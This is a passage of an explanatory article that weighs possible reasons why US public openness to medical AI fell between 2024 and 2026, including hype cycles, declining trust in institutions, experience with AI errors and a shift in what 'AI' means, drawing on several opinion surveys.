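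1. Innovation trigger: a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: use grows, but there is more hype than proof.
3. Trough of disillusionment: excitement fades as early adopters report poor results.
4. Slope of enlightenment: early adopters see benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology.
5. Plateau of productivity: the technology becomes mainstream.

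The timing fits Tripathi's account well. Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that Gartner placed generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, at the top of the curve in 2023 and close to the trough by mid-2024. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) quotes Gartner's June 2024 judgment that generative AI had passed the peak. Ohio State ran its first wave that May, so it could have surveyed the public just after the peak and again in the slump. The fall in belief about efficiency also fits, because the model describes expectations.

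But Gartner bases its curve on research and conversations with technology suppliers and business clients, not on surveys of patients. Its latest commentary on AI (Gartner, 2026) is about reliability, cost and control within companies. The public did not go through the same cycle. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more excited than concerned about AI in daily life fell from 15% in December 2022 to 10% in August 2023, when enthusiasm should have been near its height.

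Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test in *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics*. They surveyed about 3,100 US adults in May 2023 and a similar number in November 2025, two months before Ohio State's second wave. Comfort with primary care led by AI fell by 1 point, with a range from a 4-point fall to a 2-point rise. The share who thought AI was better than clinicians at diagnosis rose by 4 points, although disillusionment should have lowered it. The sample is weaker than Ohio State's because respondents volunteered after finishing unrelated online surveys, but the researchers recruited both rounds the same way.

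Researchers also disagree about how often technologies follow the curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for it in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies. The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* acknowledges that some technologies never leave the trough. But *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 emerging technologies in which most followed the general pattern.

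If The Economist's estimate applied to medical AI, the chance of a recovery would be about 40%. The estimate is a poor guide to a technology that most physicians already use, but it shows that a recovery is far from certain. Tripathi's dates are later than the model implies. Gartner says the whole cycle often takes three to five years, so if the trigger was ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the plateau would come between late 2025 and late 2027.

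Two survey waves can show only a fall in openness, which all the explanations predict. A third would have to find at least 47% of people open to AI in health care for the rise to exceed the margin of error on a change. The share who believe AI improves efficiency should also recover, to about 60% or more. Even both increases wouldn't confirm the model, because openness could also rise if people regained confidence in hospitals. The third wave would have to show that people had become more realistic, accepting AI for tasks it does well and still rejecting it for others. A low result in 2031 would refute the forecast, though one in 2027 would not.

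### A general souring on AI

General concern about AI did not grow between the two waves, which is evidence against the idea that people turned against AI for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as jobs, misinformation or dislike of the companies that make it. Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the rise in concern came earlier, between December 2022 (38%) and August 2023 (52%).

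This is the main weakness of the explanation, though Pew's question could have missed a change. The question offers only three answers, so people who were already more concerned than excited in 2024 could not report that they had since become more worried. Some specific worries grew. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

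Confidence in large technology companies also fell. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, found that 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them, down from 27% in June 2024. The evidence on misinformation supports this explanation less, because KFF found that fewer people in 2026 than in 2024 doubted they could tell true chatbot information from false, although it asked different questions in the two years.

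Changes within groups offer more support. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that excitement also dropped among adults under 30, the group that became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on patients. In the surveys by Rader and colleagues, comfort with AI-led primary care fell 8 points among people aged 18 to 34.

Political parties show a similar link. Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats for several years, but by June 2025 the two were nearly level, at 50% and 51%, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reproduces a Pew analysis. Over roughly the same period, Rader and colleagues found that comfort with AI-led primary care fell by 9 points among Democrats and rose by 5 among Republicans. In Gallup's 2026 poll, confidence in large technology companies was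 29% among Republicans and 13% among Democrats.

General attitudes to AI therefore probably affect attitudes to medical AI. But the shifts in opinion that Rader and colleagues measured nearly canceled each other out, so they explain a growing division between the parties better than they explain a national fall in openness.

### Falling trust in medicine

People who lose trust in hospitals and insurers may become warier of any new tool these organizations adopt. This explanation has an advantage over the others because it can also account for the rise in self-directed use that KFF found over the same period. Someone who distrusts the medical system has no reason to give up a chatbot at home, and may have more reason to use one.

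Gallup's figures on confidence also fit this explanation. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the medical system fell from 36% in June 2024 to 32% in June 2025 and 28% in June 2026, a record low according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). If the 2024 poll had the same 4-point margin of error as the 2026 one, the margin on the change is about 5.7 points, so the 8-point fall is probably real. Confidence fell more for the medical system over those two years than for any of the other 16 institutions on Gallup's list. Large technology companies had the second-largest fall.

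But people did not lose confidence in their own doctors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked whether people were confident that their primary health care provider gave trustworthy information about public health. In September 2024, 88% were confident, compared with 87% in August 2026. SSRS drew the 2026 sample from the panel it uses for Ohio State's polls. A person's own doctor is the one most likely to use AI in their care, so this result seriously weakens the explanation.

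The center's question covers information, not treatment or technology, and people can trust a doctor but distrust the hospital that buys the software. They may also have lost confidence in the regulators who oversee the software. Confidence in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves AI-enabled medical devices, fell from 73% to 59% over the same period. The decline came in 2025, before Ohio State's second wave. None of these polls tested whether people who lost confidence in the agency also became less open to medical AI.

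There is less evidence on insurers. In SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (2026), 32% called prior authorization a "major burden". The survey ran from January 13 to 20, 2026, overlapping with Ohio State's interviews. That single result cannot show whether frustration had grown since 2024.

The age pattern in Gallup's poll resembles Pew's results on medical AI. Only 20% of adults aged 18 to 34 had confidence in the medical system, compared with 34% of those 55 and over. The party pattern differs from the one for AI-led care, because Republicans (30%) and Democrats (26%) were about equally confident. With only a few hundred people in each group, the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

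### Experience with AI's mistakes

Hiten Patel, a family physician at Ohio State, attributes the fall to people's experience with AI. In WXYZ's *New data shows that trust in AI for health advice is slipping*, a Detroit television report, he says that AI has entered people's personal and working lives and that they have seen its limitations. He adds that about 70% of Americans are concerned about privacy when AI is used in their health care, which matches the figure from Ohio State's 2024 poll. The figure is no evidence that privacy concerns had grown, whether Patel was quoting that poll or an unpublished new result.

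If bad experiences caused the fall, openness should have dropped mostly among people who use AI. About half of adults don't use chatbots, and The Next Web (2026) reports from Pew's data that 60% of those non-users put it down to lack of interest. If opinion had changed only among the other half, their openness would have had to fall by about 20 points to lower the national figure by ten:

10 points / 0.49 ≈ 20 points

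A fall that large is hard to reconcile with surveys in which users trust AI health information far more than non-users do. But that comparison is not conclusive, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it, and users could have lost a lot of trust and still have more than non-users.

A Danish study shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked the same 5,899 people how the benefits of AI in health care compared with its risks, first shortly before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and again in 2024.

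| Group | Benefits greater, 2022 | Benefits greater, 2024 | Risks greater, 2022 | Risks greater, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT by 2024 | 61.5% | 55.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Had not used it | 35.1% | 29.3% | 3.5% | 6.6% |

In 2024, the share of people who saw mainly benefits was 26 points higher among ChatGPT users than among non-users. The gap was just as large before anyone in the study could have used ChatGPT, so using it does not appear to have caused the difference.

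The favorable share also fell by 5.8 points among both ChatGPT users and non-users, so direct experience is unlikely to have been the main cause in Denmark. It may even have made some people more favorable. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who later used ChatGPT came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of non-users. Isaksen and colleagues found that this difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, but they could not rule out other causes, such as news coverage or experience with other AI tools. Their participants had an average age of 65, about half had diabetes, and the study ended in 2024, when Ohio State's comparison begins.

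People can also learn about AI's errors secondhand. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have read about one that gave dangerous advice, or about an insurer whose software denied claims. Such reports could reduce openness among non-users too, which makes them a more plausible cause of a large national fall than direct experience.

The surveys by Rader and colleagues give this idea mixed support. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about generative AI rose from 26.5% to 42.9%, but overall comfort with AI-led care hardly changed. Among adults aged 18 to 34, awareness rose by 24 points and comfort with AI-led primary care fell. The researchers asked how much people had heard but not whether it was good or bad, so the rise in awareness could reflect stories of errors, successes or both.

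### A change in what "AI" means

The fall could also come from a change in what respondents pictured when asked about AI, for example from note-taking software in 2024 to a chatbot in 2026. If so, openness should fall less on questions that define the technology or the task than on Ohio State's general question.

Several results fit that prediction. Pew's question about AI's effect on patients' health specifies diagnosis and treatment, and Yam and colleagues found little change in the national answers to it. Comfort with AI-led primary care also barely changed in the surveys by Rader and colleagues.

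A Japanese study controlled the definition more strictly. Suzuki, Tamori and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine*, used the same questionnaire in 2018 and 2025, both times defining medical AI as care in which AI determines the diagnosis and treatment without a physician. The public's average willingness to use it was 3.23 out of 5 in 2018 and 3.35 in 2025, a difference that could be due to chance. The change was +0.13 standard deviations, with a range from −0.01 to 0.27. Ohio State's fall was equivalent to about −0.25, well outside that range. Belief that AI would make physicians more efficient did not change significantly either.

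The Japanese result is only indirect evidence about the United States. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, and the 2025 group was better educated, which could have hidden a decline. Willingness might also have risen until 2024 and then fallen. Pew's question on comfort specifies tasks too, yet comfort probably fell by a few points.

The greatest weakness of the explanation that "AI" changed meaning is that no pollster asked Americans in both years what they pictured when they heard the word. Rader and colleagues warn that their respondents' understanding of generative AI probably changed, and that they cannot easily separate this from a change in opinion. Even if the meaning did change, the fall would still matter to hospitals, because patients told in 2026 that a clinic uses "AI" will react to whatever the word suggests to them now.

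### Which explanations the data can separate

A rough calculation shows how much of the fall each trend could explain. Suppose that people who hold a certain view, such as confidence in the medical system, are more open to AI in their care than people who don't. If the share who hold that view changes and nothing else does, the effect is:

change in openness = change in the share who hold the view × gap in openness between the two groups

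The 40-point gap assumed in the table is generous. In Pew's June survey, the gap in comfort between upper-income and lower-income adults was 21 points.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | Fall in openness it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 52% | 0.4 points |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 71% | 2.8 points |
| Confident in large technology companies | 27% | 20% | 2.8 points |
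| Confident in the medical system | 36% | 28% | 3.2 points |
| Confident in the FDA's health information | 73% | 59% | 5.6 points |
| Confident in their own provider's health information | 88% | 87% | 0.4 points |

No single trend comes close to 10 points. Adding the trends together would count some people twice, because many probably lost confidence in several institutions. The calculation also leaves out changes in strength, such as a move from "some" confidence to "very little". But if the true fall was nearer to 5 points, the lower end of its range, a loss of confidence in institutions could account for much of it.

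The published data rule out general concerns about AI and confidence in people's own providers as the main cause, because both hardly changed between the waves. Direct experience is also unlikely to be the main cause, though the evidence against it is weaker. Lower confidence in institutions and a change in what "AI" means may both have contributed, but the published data cannot separate their effects.

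The hype cycle is harder to compare with the other explanations because it describes a pattern more than a cause. Bad experiences, news of errors and lower confidence in technology companies could all produce a peak and a slump. Tripathi's account differs only in predicting a recovery, so testing it requires new polls.

Ohio State could narrow down the causes by comparing how openness changed among Democrats and Republicans between the two waves. A fall mainly among Democrats would point to politics and distrust of technology companies. A similar fall in both parties would fit better with declining confidence in the medical system. With perhaps 400 members of each party per wave, the margin of error on each party's change would be about 8 points, so only a large difference between the parties would be convincing.
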